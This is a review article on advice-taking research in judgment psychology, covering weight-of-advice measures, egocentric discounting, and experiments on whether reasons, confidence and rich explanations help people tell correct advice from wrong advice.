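# How reasons, confidence and expertise affect advice-taking, from human advisors to AI

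## How is the weight given to advice measured?

Advice-taking research is a branch of the psychology of judgment. It studies what people do when someone else offers an answer to a question they have to settle themselves, as when a doctor hears a colleague's diagnosis or a manager reads a consultant's sales forecast. Since the 1990s, psychologists have done most of this work in the laboratory, where they can change one feature of the advice at a time, such as the reasons behind it or the advisor's confidence or title, and record how far people follow it. In some newer experiments the advisor is a computer program, which sometimes explains its answers. Experiments with human advisors and with computer advisors both need a number for how much a person followed the advice, and that number is easy to misread.

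### The judge-advisor experiment

Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced the standard design in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. Earlier research on decisions had paid little attention to people who decide with the help of others, according to Chang's (2014) thesis, *Is It Best to Have It All*. Sniezek and Buckley wanted studies that would "represent the social aspect of many important decision making situations".

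The design has two roles, a judge and an advisor, and three steps. First, the judge answers a question alone, for example by guessing the year of a historical event. The experimenter then shows the judge the advisor's answer to the same question. Finally, the judge answers again and can keep the first answer, adopt the advisor's or give a different one. The judge alone is responsible for the final answer, and in many experiments the judge earns money if it is accurate. Chang distinguishes judgment tasks, in which the judge gives a number, from choice tasks, in which the judge picks one of several options.

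For judgment tasks the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, call the same formula the "Advice Taking coefficient" and credit it to a 1997 paper by Harvey and Fischer. If a judge first estimates 100, receives advice of 140 and ends at 112, the judge has moved 12 units out of a possible 40, so the weight is 0.30. The weight would be 0 if the judge stayed at 100 and 1 if the judge moved to 140.

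The weight of advice can't show whether this judge should have listened more, because the formula doesn't include the true value. If the true value is 130, the final estimate of 112 is off by 18, and a weight of 0.50 would have brought the judge to 120 and cut the error to 10. If the true value is 90, the same estimate is off by 22, a weight of 0.50 would have raised the error to 30, and the judge should have ignored the advice. So when a treatment raises the weight of advice, it has made people more willing to follow advice, but not necessarily more accurate.

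### What an average weight can hide

The formula also has smaller problems. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero, and it is negative when a judge moves away from the advice.

Averages are a bigger problem because they can hide what individual judges do. A mean weight of 0.30 could come from a hundred judges who each move 30% of the way to the advice, or from thirty who adopt it outright and seventy who ignore it. The second pattern is common in real data. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, cite four experiments by Soll and Larrick in which judges chose either their own estimate or the advisor's in close to half of the cases, averaged the two equally in about a fifth, and settled on some other mixture in the rest.

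The weight also depends on how far the advice is from the judge's first estimate. In six experiments that varied this distance continuously, Schultze and colleagues found that judges gave less weight both to very distant advice and to very near advice. Earlier researchers had concluded that the weight simply falls as distance grows. When advice was near, judges often kept their first answer, yet their confidence in it rose more than it did after distant advice. A judge who says 100, hears 101 and stays at 100 has a weight of 0 but may well have used the advice as confirmation. Two experiments with different typical distances can therefore produce different weights even if the judges are equally receptive.

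### Egocentric discounting and the 50% benchmark

The most consistent result from judgment tasks is that people move less than halfway from their own estimate to the advisor's. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020 and reports an average shift of about one-third of the distance. People give their own estimate more weight than another person's, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. Even so, advice usually helps, and a single piece of advice reduces error in estimation tasks by about 20%.

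The word "discounting" implies that advice has a correct weight, which most researchers take to be 50%. Two people who estimate independently will often err on opposite sides of the truth, and averaging their estimates then cancels part of the error. If neither person is more accurate than the other, there is no reason to favour either estimate, and the plain average is the best combination.

That "if" carries a lot of weight. Bednarik and Schultze work out what a judge should do when the two people differ in ability. They assume that both estimates are independent and centred on the truth, and they measure each person's unreliability by error variance, which is the average squared distance between estimate and truth. The best weight on the advice is then

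best weight = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + advisor's error variance)

When the judge's and advisor's variances are equal, the model gives advice a weight of 50%. The weight is 75% if the judge's variance is three times the advisor's, and 25% if the advisor's is three times the judge's. The table below applies the model to three weights and shows the share of the judge's original error variance that remains after the advice.

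| Advisor's error variance | Best weight | Left at weight 0.30 | Left at weight 0.50 | Left at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third of the judge's | 0.75 | 52% | 33% | 25% |
| Same as the judge's | 0.50 | 58% | 50% | 50% |
| Three times the judge's | 0.25 | 76% | 100% | 75% |

A weight of 0.30 can be far too low, slightly too low or about right, depending on how accurate the advisor is compared with the judge. If the advisor is much better, a judge who uses this weight loses much of the accuracy the advice could have added. If the two are equally accurate, the loss is fairly small, because the judge removes 42% of the error variance when averaging the two estimates would have removed 50%. If the advisor is much worse, 0.30 is nearly the best weight, and averaging gains the judge nothing.

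The 50% benchmark is reasonable in many laboratory studies, because the judge and the advisor come from the same pool of participants and the judge has no information about which of them is better. It is not reasonable when the advisor is an expert or is incompetent. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on egocentric discounting, also argues that many experimenters never calculate the ideal weight for their own task and don't report enough for a reader to calculate it. The chapter describes a 2017 experiment in which Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt gave people estimates openly labelled as the output of a random number generator. The ideal weight was zero, but participants gave these estimates roughly as much weight as they gave to human advisors who had not been presented as highly expert. Measured against the 50% benchmark, the participants were discounting the advice, even though they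 were giving it too much weight.

Judges still have good reason to average, because fine-tuning the weights requires knowing who is better and by how much. People have only a rough idea of this, although they tell good advice from bad more often than chance. Bednarik and Schultze show that a judge who badly overrates her own ability can do worse by weighting than by plain averaging, at least when the two people are about equally good. Their model also offers one possible explanation for the familiar finding that judges move about a third of the way toward the advice. If a judge believes her error variance is half the advisor's when the two are in fact equal, she will move exactly a third of the way. On this account, she combines the estimates correctly but overrates her own accuracy. Psychologists have proposed several other explanations for why people discount advice.

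### Choice tasks and discrimination

When the judge has to pick an option, there is no numerical estimate to shift, so the natural measure is how often people switch to the advisor's answer. The evidence that people discount advice is weaker in these tasks. Kämmer and colleagues describe studies of betting games and mathematics problems in which participants frequently adopted the advice. In one forecasting task, people predicted whether a hypothetical share price would rise or fall, and they relied on advisors more than the advisors' track records warranted. Kämmer and colleagues leave open whether egocentric discounting is general or specific to numerical estimates.

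A single switching rate, like an average weight, mixes good advice with bad. Researchers can avoid this by measuring separately how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept incorrect advice. The difference between these two rates is called discrimination. In the invented example below, an experimenter adds a feature to the advice and counts only the cases where the advisor contradicts the judge's first answer.

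| Result | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added feature | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| With it: more acceptance of all advice | 75% | 55% | 20 points |
| With it: more acceptance of correct advice only | 75% | 40% | 35 points |
| With it: no change | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

Acceptance of correct advice rises from 60% to 75% in both the second and third rows, so an experimenter who tested only correct advice could not tell whether people had become more compliant (second row) or better at knowing when to comply (third row).

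The accuracy of the final answers can't replace these measures, because it also depends on how good the advisor is. Suppose each question has two options, so that a judge who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer. If the advisor is right in 80% of the disagreements, the general rise in acceptance lifts final accuracy from 60% to 69%. If the advisor is right in half of them, accuracy stays at 60%, and if the advisor is right in only 20%, it falls to 51%. The judges behave the same way in all three cases, and their discrimination is 20 points throughout.

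For judgment tasks, the equivalent check compares the weight people give to accurate advice with the weight they give to inaccurate advice. An average across all advice does not show whether the two differ.

### Seeing the advice first

All of these measures require the judge to give an estimate before hearing the advice. Outside the laboratory, people often hear the advice first, so there is no initial estimate to put into the formula and researchers have to compare groups instead.

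In *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, Koehler and Beauregard (2006) asked students to date 100 historical events, such as the founding of the Hudson's Bay Company. Some students gave their own date before seeing another student's guess, while others saw the guess first. In the first experiment, the median gap between a student's date and the guess was 10 years for those who saw the guess first and 50 years for those who answered first.

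That much could be sensible use of information. But all the students also judged the probability that the true year lay within a certain interval around the other person's guess. Both groups had the same information by then, yet those who had seen the guess before answering gave an average probability of 53.1%, compared with 48.1% for those who had answered first. (The interval contained the true year only 18.5% of the time.) Koehler and Beauregard call this an illusion of confirmation. The guess pulls a person's own answer towards it, and because the person does not fully notice the pull, they mistake the closeness for independent agreement. In their third experiment, they told students who had already seen the guess to write down what they would have said without it. Those answers still lay a median of 20 years from the guess, compared with 55 for students who had answered before seeing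 it.

Seeing advice first can also push people's own estimates away from it. Kämmer and colleagues report a 2015 study by Rader and colleagues in which people who had to form an independent opinion after seeing the advice gave answers further from the advisor's than people who had answered beforehand. Koehler and Beauregard's third experiment used a similar request for independence and found the opposite, so the direction of the effect is not settled. In either case, an answer that someone gives after seeing advice is a poor substitute for a first estimate.

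### What the typical experiment leaves out

Kämmer and colleagues also describe the typical conditions of this research. The judge is usually a student or another layperson who works alone and decides within minutes for a small payment. The advisor is another participant, whom the judge does not know and will not meet again, and the judge normally has not asked for the advice. The reviewers note that unsolicited advice from anonymous strangers plays only a minor role in organizations.

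Field studies of managers and company founders capture much of what laboratory experiments leave out, since the decisions are real and the adviser and the decision-maker often know each other. Laboratory experiments can measure the use of advice cleanly, but field researchers mostly ask people afterwards how much advice they sought, and have found it difficult to measure how much of it they used.

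The judge there also usually receives only a number. A judge who dates an event to 1870 knows why she chose that year, but if the advisor says 1920, she can't tell whether that answer comes from a half-remembered history lesson or a blind guess. Several researchers suspect that this imbalance is one reason judges discount advice.

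## Does giving reasons make people follow advice more?

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, proposed that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the advisor's. Psychologists call this the differential-information account. If it is correct, people should give more weight to advice that comes with an explanation.

That prediction is easy to test, but few researchers have tested it directly. Most have tested the account's other predictions or compared one kind of reason with another.

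### What the account implies

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, argues that a judge weighs two opinions by the evidence she can find for each. She can search her memory for evidence that supports her own answer, but for the advisor's answer she has little beyond the fact that somebody gave it, so she will favour her own, other things being equal. In his first study, 30 students dated 15 historical events, saw another student's date for each and then answered again, with a small bonus for each accurate final answer. The mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.50.

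Yaniv gives no formula for turning evidence into weight, so here is a toy example. Suppose a judge counts the reasons she can think of for her own date and for the advisor's, and the weight of advice is the advisor's share of the total. With three reasons for her own date and one for the advisor's, the weight is 0.25. If she knew more history and had seven reasons for her own date, it would fall to 0.13, and if she had none, it would rise to 1. If the advisor instead told her two more reasons for his date, each side would have three and the weight would be 0.50.

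Yaniv found that more knowledgeable students discounted the advice more. Even a judge who never thought about reasons should do this, because a student who knows more history than her classmates is more accurate than a random classmate, and the best weight on a less accurate advisor's estimate is below 50%.

### Judges with no opinion of their own

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, ran a more drastic test, in which some judges had no basis for an opinion. They asked 67 students to estimate the calories in 20 foods. One group saw the name of each food, gave an estimate and then saw five estimates by other people. The other, "blindfolded" group saw a letter instead of the name, along with six estimates by people who had known what the food was.

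Students who could see the food's name kept their first answer in 52.5% of cases. Their final estimates were off by 76 calories on average, compared with 66 for students who didn't know what food they were judging. The difference was 0.64 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much participants differ from one another. The students who didn't know the food could still have used the advice better, since the plain average of the six estimates was off by only 55 calories.

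In a second study with 89 participants, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel no longer asked for a first estimate, and the blindfolded group was again more accurate by about 10 calories. Just knowing the name of the food made people weigh the other estimates less evenly.

All this fits the differential-information account, but blindfolding judges takes away more than their reasons. A blindfolded judge also has no first answer to defend and no cause to think herself better than the advisors. Any theory in which people favour their own opinion implies that they will weigh advice more evenly when they have no opinion of their own.

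Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, instead addressed the imbalance by letting judges collect more information in favour of the advice. Their participants also estimated calories, but for pictured dishes. In the first of three experiments, 35 students saw a single piece of advice per dish. In the other two, participants could request as many further estimates as they liked before they answered again. They took between 7 and 11 on average, and more when the first piece of advice was far from their own answer.

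When the advice was far from the judges' own estimates and the advisors largely agreed, judges gave it an average weight of 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a single distant estimate in the first experiment. When the advisors disagreed about as much as real people do, the average weight was only 0.22. Hütter and Ache conclude that judges give more weight to advice when they have sampled more of it.

This is weaker support than it looks. Participants decided how many estimates to see, so those who already doubted their own answer may have chosen to see more. Eight people who agree are also better evidence than one person, even if none of them gives a reason, so a sensible judge should move further towards them. Hütter and Ache deliberately counted opinions rather than reasons. They point out that people see others' judgments more often than the reasons behind them, and that someone who judges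 by intuition may have no concrete reasons or may construct them afterwards.

### Discounting that reasons can't explain

*Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) challenges the account most directly. If people favour their own answer because they know the reasons that led them to it, they should still favour that answer when they believe it is someone else's.

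To test this, Trouche and colleagues secretly swapped participants' own answers with the advice they received. In the first of four experiments, 99 online workers in the United States estimated life expectancy in eight countries. They then saw each question again with another participant's answer and a reminder of their own, and could revise it. On one question the reminder was false. For example, the experimenters told a participant who had answered 72 that she had answered 67 and that another participant had said 72. If she consulted her original reasons, they should support the "advice", and she should move towards it. The analysis covers 76 people, because it excludes the 23% of participants who said afterwards that they had noticed a change.

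In all four experiments, these participants favoured the answer they thought was their own, even though it wasn't. Trouche and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Harvey and Harries, who asked people to combine several forecasts. When another person's forecast was falsely labelled as their own, people gave it as much weight as forecasts they had really made.

A defender of the account could reply that people invent reasons for whatever answer they believe they gave. Trouche and colleagues think this is unlikely, because in one of their experiments time pressure did not reduce the discounting, even though it left people less time to invent reasons. That result doesn't settle the matter, since people can think of a flimsy reason very quickly.

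Another possible reply is that a quick guess at life expectancy in a foreign country involves hardly any reasoning, so the participants had few reasons to recover. But Trouche and colleagues can also point to Soll and Mannes, who removed the cues that judges had used to make their first estimates and found that the judges discounted advice just as much. They also found that the judges overrated themselves, but this didn't explain all of the discounting.

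Trouche and colleagues suggest that people evolved to be wary of what others tell them, because other people's interests rarely match their own exactly. They call this vigilant conservatism. On this account, a judge keeps her own view unless she trusts the advisor enough or finds the advisor's arguments strong enough. Trouche and colleagues therefore also expect reasons to raise the weight of advice, but only when the judge finds those reasons convincing.

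*Context of advice* follows the same line of thought, and *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another thesis chapter, reports an experiment on this kind of wariness. Seventeen people dated historical events with help from two advisors. The experimenters told them that one advisor would always give the best advice possible and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them, but a computer generated both advisors' answers in the same way. Participants also rated how honest each piece of advice seemed. Even when they rated advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the first advisor and 0.48 if it came from the second, a difference of 0.78 standard deviations.

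Neither advisor explained anything, so participants knew equally little about either one's reasons. Suspicion alone lowered the weight they gave the advice. The comparison included only 15 people, although an earlier study with the same design had produced the same result. The comparison also doesn't show that suspicion causes discounting in ordinary experiments, where the advisor is a fellow student with nothing to gain from a wrong answer.

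Trouche and colleagues' experiments suggest that the strict version of the differential-information account, which says that people weigh the actual reasons behind each opinion, is wrong. Giving reasons might still make people weigh advice more, whatever causes them to discount it. Testing this requires experiments that vary the reasons but keep the advice the same.

### Gut feeling and market research

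Tzioti, Wierenga and van Osselaer (2014) ran three such experiments in *The Effect of Intuitive Advice Justification on Advice Taking*. The details here come from the earlier version in Tzioti's 2010 dissertation, *Let Me Give You a Piece of Advice*.

Tzioti starts from two rival predictions. One is that any reason will make judges follow advice more, because it gives them some insight into the advisor's thinking. This would match a 1978 study in which Langer, Blank and Chanowitz found that people complied more with a request that came with a reason, even an empty one. The other is that judges will use the reason to assess how good the advice is, so a bad reason could make them follow it less.

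In the first experiment, 76 students played a junior product manager who had to recommend for or against launching an American brand of potato chips in Italy. They marked their view on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely), read a colleague's advice and marked their view again. The colleague always favoured the launch and made the same three points, such as that Italians are keen on American products. Some students read only these points. For others, each point began with a phrase such as "My gut tells me" or "The market research data tell me", depending on the group. Tzioti counted the advice as 100, so a student who moved from 60 to 72 gave the advice a weight of 0.30.

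The second experiment, with 118 students, used the same task, but the colleague was either another junior manager or a senior one. In the third, 102 students chose whether a studio should market *Case 39* or *Shutter Island*, and the colleague always preferred *Shutter Island*. The table shows the mean weight of advice in all three experiments.

| Task | Advisor | Gut feeling | No stated basis | Analysis |
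|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snack launch (experiment 1) | Colleague | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Snack launch (experiment 2) | Junior | 0.00 | not tested | 0.30 |
| Snack launch (experiment 2) | Senior | 0.25 | not tested | 0.33 |
| Film choice (experiment 3) | Junior | 0.28 | not tested | 0.33 |
| Film choice (experiment 3) | Senior | 0.50 | not tested | 0.31 |

In the first experiment, people gave more weight to advice said to be based on data than to advice with no stated basis, and less weight to advice said to be based on gut feeling. Each difference was about half a standard deviation. So giving a reason doesn't always help. The evidence for a difference between data and gut feeling is strong, but the evidence that either differs from no stated basis is weaker. Tzioti reports a one-sided p-value of .04 for each of those comparisons, and the usual two-sided test gives about .07.

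A bigger problem with reading this as an experiment on reasons is that Tzioti varied where the colleague claimed to have got the arguments, rather than whether the colleague gave any. Even the students who got no stated basis for the advice got arguments, such as "Italians are keen on American products." "The market research data tell me" is barely a reason, because the students never saw any data. If that claim is true, it is useful to the judge, because she learns that the colleague has seen evidence that she hasn't. But a colleague can make the claim without having seen any evidence.

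The other two experiments show when a gut feeling influences people. For the snack launch, a senior manager's gut feeling had a weight of 0.25 and a junior manager's had none, while the weight of analysis barely changed with rank. Tzioti argues that intuition improves with experience, so people use the advisor's rank to judge how far to trust it. For the film, the senior manager's gut feeling had more influence than the senior manager's analysis, by 0.57 standard deviations.

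Tzioti and colleagues attribute the film result to the type of product, with intuition counting for more when the product is an experience. The evidence for this is weak, because no single experiment compared the two tasks, which differ in many ways, and the two-sided p-value for the interaction between rank and kind of reason in the film experiment is again about .07.

*Advisor gender and advice justification in advice taking* tests the same contrast on people who are not students. The experimenters recruited 347 online workers in the United States and 137 Brazilian professionals from banks, oil companies and other firms. Participants said how strongly they recommended launching an electric boiler, then read advice from "Peter" or "Anna" that opened with phrases much like Tzioti's.

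Both samples gave more weight to analysis than to gut feeling, but the effect was smaller than among Tzioti's students who heard from a junior colleague. The test statistics correspond to about 0.24 standard deviations for the online workers and 0.41 for the professionals, or roughly 0.07 and 0.11 on the weight of advice. The online workers gave more weight to analysis than to intuition only when the advice came from Peter, not when it came from Anna. Among the professionals, the effect did not clearly differ between the two advisors.

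The boiler case also included a reason to resist the advice, since the company expected a return of 9.2% on the boiler and normally required at least 10%. Both advisors still recommended the launch, and participants were more willing to follow the advice when it included an unsupported mention of market research. The boiler and the potato chips were fictional, so there are no sales figures to show whether following the advice was a mistake.

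### Reasons as cover

People may also want reasons so that they can defend the decision later. *Advisor gender and advice justification in advice taking* offers this as one explanation for why people prefer advice based on analysis. A manager whose product fails can defend the decision more easily with "the data supported it" than with "my colleague had a hunch".

Auditors are a natural group in which to look for this motive, because they must be able to justify their judgments to others. Yaniv cites Kennedy, Kleinmuntz and Peecher (1997), who found that accountants on complex audit tasks ask for advice partly to make their decisions more justifiable. *Reducing egocentric advice discounting* (Georgiev, 2020) reports that in the 1997 experiment, a judgment seemed justifiable if the person had asked for advice, even if they had not followed it.

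If this motive is common, the usual laboratory experiment will understate how much reasons matter at work, because a student estimating the date of the Suez Canal doesn't have to justify the answer to anyone. Even so, reasons may not improve decisions, because people who must justify their choices have a motive to prefer advice that is easy to defend, which isn't always the advice most likely to be right.

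### Explained forecasts

Researchers on business forecasting came to the question from a practical complaint. Companies buy forecasting software, and their managers then ignore its forecasts or adjust them, often for the worse. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, asked whether the wording of an explanation could change this. (A DSS, or decision support system, is software that helps a person decide.)

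Gönül and colleagues gave 116 business students 30 graphs, each with a system's forecast for the next period and a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. Every forecast came with an explanation. Some students got short explanations and others long ones, in either confident or tentative language. The students then made their own final forecasts, and the researchers measured acceptance by how little the students changed what the system had given them.

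Students accepted the ranges more when the explanations were long, when they were confidently worded, and when they had higher information value. Length may have helped because longer explanations contain more useful information, or because people take length as a sign of quality.

These students saw the advice before they made any forecast, so there were no first estimates from which to calculate the weight of advice. Every student also saw the same forecasts. The experiment therefore measures how much the wording changed acceptance, but not whether students became better at deciding which forecasts to accept. Gönül and colleagues note that almost nobody had studied whether explanations help users accept such advice wisely.

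### Reasons against no reasons

None of the experiments on gender or on the length of explanations included a group that got no reasons, so they can't show whether giving reasons makes people follow advice more. Few studies include such a group, and Gönül and colleagues knew of only one on decision support systems, by Lawrence and others. It compared technical explanations of how the system had produced a forecast with managerial ones about what the forecast meant. Either kind increased users' confidence and their acceptance of the forecasts.

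In 2010, Tzioti, who studied human advisors, believed hers was the first study of how justification affects advice-taking. A problem with her first experiment is that the comparison group also received arguments. Ten years later, Georgiev still found little work on whether reasons close the information gap, and tested this in an experiment for a master's thesis.

Georgiev recruited 118 people, mostly through convenience sampling, and asked them to date ten historical events. Half saw another person's estimate, and half saw the same estimate with a brief account of that person's reasoning. Both groups discounted the advice, and the reasons made no statistically significant difference.

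This is the closest test of the original prediction, and it did not support it, but it can't rule out a modest effect. With about 59 people in each group, it had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, but only about a 25% chance of detecting a quarter of a standard deviation, which is about the size of the effect of analysis among the online workers who advised on the boiler.

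An average effect of zero could also come from two opposite effects that cancel out. Most people's reasons for dating an event are not very good. If an advisor explains that he once read a book about the canal, the judge has reason to shift her estimate towards his, but if he explains that he picked the middle of the century, she has reason to keep her own, and might have given his answer more weight without the explanation. Honest reasons could then raise the weight of some advice and lower the weight of the rest, which would leave judges better off even if the average weight stayed the same.

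An experimenter can detect that only by looking at good and bad advice separately, which these studies did not do. Tzioti's advisors always recommended the same thing, as did Peter and Anna, and their cases had no correct answer. Georgiev's questions had correct answers, but he compared the average weight in each group. So where reasons or the mention of data raised acceptance, they may have raised it for all advice or only for correct advice. That depends on whether people can tell a good reason from a bad one.

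## Can people tell good reasons from bad ones?

Testing whether people can tell good reasons from bad ones requires questions with known answers and a comparison group that gets the same advice without the reasons. Graeber, Roth and Schesch had both in *Explanations* (2024), along with thousands of explanations that ordinary people had given in their own words.

### Financial questions with and without reasons

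In the first stage of their study, 466 people in the United States answered 15 multiple-choice questions about money. They recorded a spoken explanation for each answer, which produced 6,910 usable recordings with a median length of 26 seconds. One question asked how much the money in a savings account will buy after a year if it earns 2.5% interest while prices rise by 3%. Another asked whether actively managed funds, whose managers choose the investments, earn more after fees than passive funds, which follow the market. (Financial economists broadly agree that they don't.)

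In the second stage, 1,103 other people answered the same questions, received one speaker's answer to each and then answered again. Listeners were randomly assigned to get either the speaker's answer alone or the answer with the explanation. Some speakers and listeners could win $10, listeners for a correct answer and speakers if the listener they advised ended up with the correct answer. Speakers therefore gained nothing by pushing an answer they doubted, and the listeners knew this.

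In 21% of cases, a listener with a wrong answer met a speaker with the correct one, and in 20% it was the other way round. The table shows how often listeners switched to the speaker's answer in each situation. The middle rows come from follow-up experiments in which new listeners also saw the speaker's confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, or read a transcript of the explanation.

| What the listener received | Switched to a correct answer | Switched to a wrong answer | Discrimination |
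|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 42.8% | 23.1% | 19.7 points |
| Answer and confidence rating | 43.4% | 22.4% | 21.0 points |
| Answer and transcript | 50.9% | 22.0% | 28.9 points |
| Answer and spoken explanation | 55.8% | 22.9% | 32.9 points |

Explanations made people accept more correct advice but did not change how much wrong advice they accepted. They helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice on 14 of the 15 questions. Transcripts had about 60% of the effect of the recordings, so most of the effect came from what the speakers said rather than how they sounded.

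The confidence ratings made no significant difference, which is odd if people follow the confidence heuristic and treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. The ratings were also mildly informative, since speakers who were right rated their confidence at 72 on average, compared with 62 for speakers who were wrong.

Even when they heard no reasons, listeners discriminated between good and bad advice by about 20 points. They could do this without judging the advice, because people who had answered wrongly tended to be less sure of themselves and so switched more readily.

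Overall accuracy changed less than the switching rates might suggest. It rose from 55.4% to 59.5% among listeners who saw only an answer, and from 55.2% to 62.7% among those who heard an explanation. In 2024 the researchers wrote that explanations "strongly" improve accuracy, but in a 2026 version of *Explanations* they wrote "somewhat", which fits these figures better. Explanations added 3.4 points to the improvement, and they could hardly have added much more, because only 21% of cases paired a listener who was wrong with a speaker who was right. A 13-point rise in switching in those cases adds just under 3 points to overall accuracy. Both versions report the same main finding, that explanations help correct answers spread but do not stop wrong ones from spreading.

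Graeber and colleagues describe the listener's decision with Bayes' rule. Take a question with two options. Let p be the probability that the speaker's answer is correct, as the listener judges it before she learns what the speaker chose, and let d be how likely she thinks the speaker is to be right. Once she knows the speaker's answer, she should believe it with probability

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × (1 − d))

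and switch if this exceeds 50%. That happens exactly when d is greater than 1 − p, so a listener who is 70% sure of her own answer should switch only if she thinks the speaker is more than 70% likely to be right. Since chance decided who heard an explanation, p was the same on average in both groups, and the explanations must have worked by changing d. They made speakers seem more reliable when the speakers were right, but on average they didn't make them seem less reliable when they were wrong.

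### Sound arguments and rich explanations

To find out why, the researchers and their assistants catalogued the arguments in all the recordings and sorted them by quality. *Annotation Scheme and Survey Instructions for "Explanations"* (Graeber, Roth and Schesch, 2025) gives examples from the question about funds. One speaker argued that the high fees for constant monitoring keep active funds from doing better, which counts as sound. Another argued that active managers can predict what the market will do, which is relevant but false and so counts as fallacious. Someone else chose active funds because "actively sounds better than passively", an irrelevant reason. Some speakers gave no argument at all.

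The next table classifies each explanation by its best argument and covers only cases in which one person was right and the other wrong. The last two columns show how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the rate of switching, compared with the speaker's answer alone. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Best argument | Share of explanations for correct answers | Share of explanations for wrong answers | Effect on switching to a correct answer | Effect on switching to a wrong answer |
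|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 55.8% | 4.7% | +18.8 | few cases |
| Fallacious | 10.5% | 51.0% | +12.1 | +4.6 |
| Irrelevant | 17.7% | 22.6% | +4.5* | −10.1 |
| None | 16.0% | 21.8% | +3.5* | −2.3* |

A cue is a feature of advice that might show how good it is, such as a detailed argument. Its cue validity is how well it predicts that the advice is correct. A sound argument is an excellent cue. In these cases, speakers who gave one were right about 92% of the time, while those whose best argument was fallacious were right less than a fifth of the time. But a cue only helps people who can recognise it. A listener who doesn't know how hard it is to predict the market, for example, can't tell that the argument about active managers is fallacious.

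Listeners could partly tell good reasons from bad ones. They responded most strongly to sound arguments, and they noticed irrelevant ones. A speaker who defended a wrong answer with an irrelevant argument would have been more persuasive with no explanation. Explanations that contained no argument made little difference, so these listeners did not simply comply with any reason, contrary to what the 1978 study by Langer and colleagues might suggest.

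Fallacious arguments, though, made listeners more willing to give up a correct answer, even though a listener who spotted the fallacy should have become less willing. Irrelevant explanations had the opposite effect. About half the explanations for wrong answers were fallacious and over a fifth were irrelevant, so the two effects almost cancelled out and the overall figure stayed at 23%.

The question about funds shows how persuasive a bad argument can be. Among speakers who gave the wrong answer, 57% argued that active managers can react quickly to the market. This argument increased the rate of switching to the wrong answer by 32 percentage points, while the sound argument about fees increased the rate of switching to the correct answer by 21 points.

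Across all 15 questions, the type of argument explains at most a quarter of the difference between how explanations worked for correct answers and for wrong ones. The richness of the explanation, which is easier to notice, explains a larger part. Graeber and colleagues defined a rich explanation as one that is detailed, comprehensive, logically structured, nuanced and adapted to its context, and had the language model GPT-4 score each explanation for richness from 0 to 10.

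Explanations for correct answers were 0.76 standard deviations richer than explanations for wrong ones. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen explanation for a correct answer is richer than one for a wrong answer about 70% of the time. Richness is therefore a weaker cue than a sound argument, but a listener who knows nothing about finance can still notice it.

Listeners followed this cue whether or not the speaker was right. When an explanation was one standard deviation richer, they were 11.4 points more likely to switch if the speaker was right and 9.5 points if the speaker was wrong. Multiplying the average of about 10.5 points by the richness gap of 0.76 standard deviations gives 8 points, about 60% of the 13 points that explanations added to discrimination. The researchers found a matching share in their own analysis, where the type of argument explained nothing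 further once they accounted for richness.

Much of the listeners' success came from a difference between the speakers. People who knew the answer had more to say, so a listener who simply preferred the fuller explanation chose the correct answer more often.

These results are correlations, so something other than richness might make rich explanations persuasive. The second version of *Explanations* (2026) therefore reports an experiment that varied richness directly. Listeners followed richer explanations more, even when independent raters judged the arguments to be identical.

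People seem to like detail outside finance as well. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations*, Zemla and colleagues asked people to rate answers from the online forum Explain Like I'm Five to questions such as why college tuition has risen. People rated the more complex explanations higher, both because they were more detailed and because they named more causes. But these quality ratings don't show whether the explanations were true.

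### When listeners can check the argument

A listener who can check the reasoning herself doesn't need to rely on richness. In the financial experiment, explanations helped most on a question about $100 that earns 2% interest a year for five years, where they improved discrimination by 26 points. Some people multiply 2% by five and get $110. Once somebody points out that the interest also earns interest, they can redo the sum and see that the answer is more than $110.

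Explanations helped least on a question about call options, where discrimination fell by 3 points. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and it becomes more valuable when the share price is more volatile. Few people without training can check an argument about how volatility affects an option's value. Two questions are too few to prove that explanations help more when people can check them, but experiments on reasoning problems also suggest this.

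In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) gave people arguments against their own answers to such problems, with no expressions of confidence. Many people switched to the correct answer, and hardly any switched to an incorrect one. The participants most confident in their first answer were as likely to change their minds as the least confident.

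In two further experiments, adults and ten-year-olds solved problems alone and then in groups. A member with the correct answer nearly always convinced the others, even when another member was more confident. Many participants could then solve new problems of the same kind on their own, so they had understood the argument and not just copied the answer.

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counterintuitive Beliefs*, studied how the correct answer to a reasoning problem spreads when most people's first intuition is wrong. In large groups, the answer spread when people could discuss it, but little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. The researchers also had people pass the answer along a chain, and it spread without loss when people passed on arguments for it. Knowing that many others had chosen the answer did not help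 it spread, and the authority of its source helped very little.

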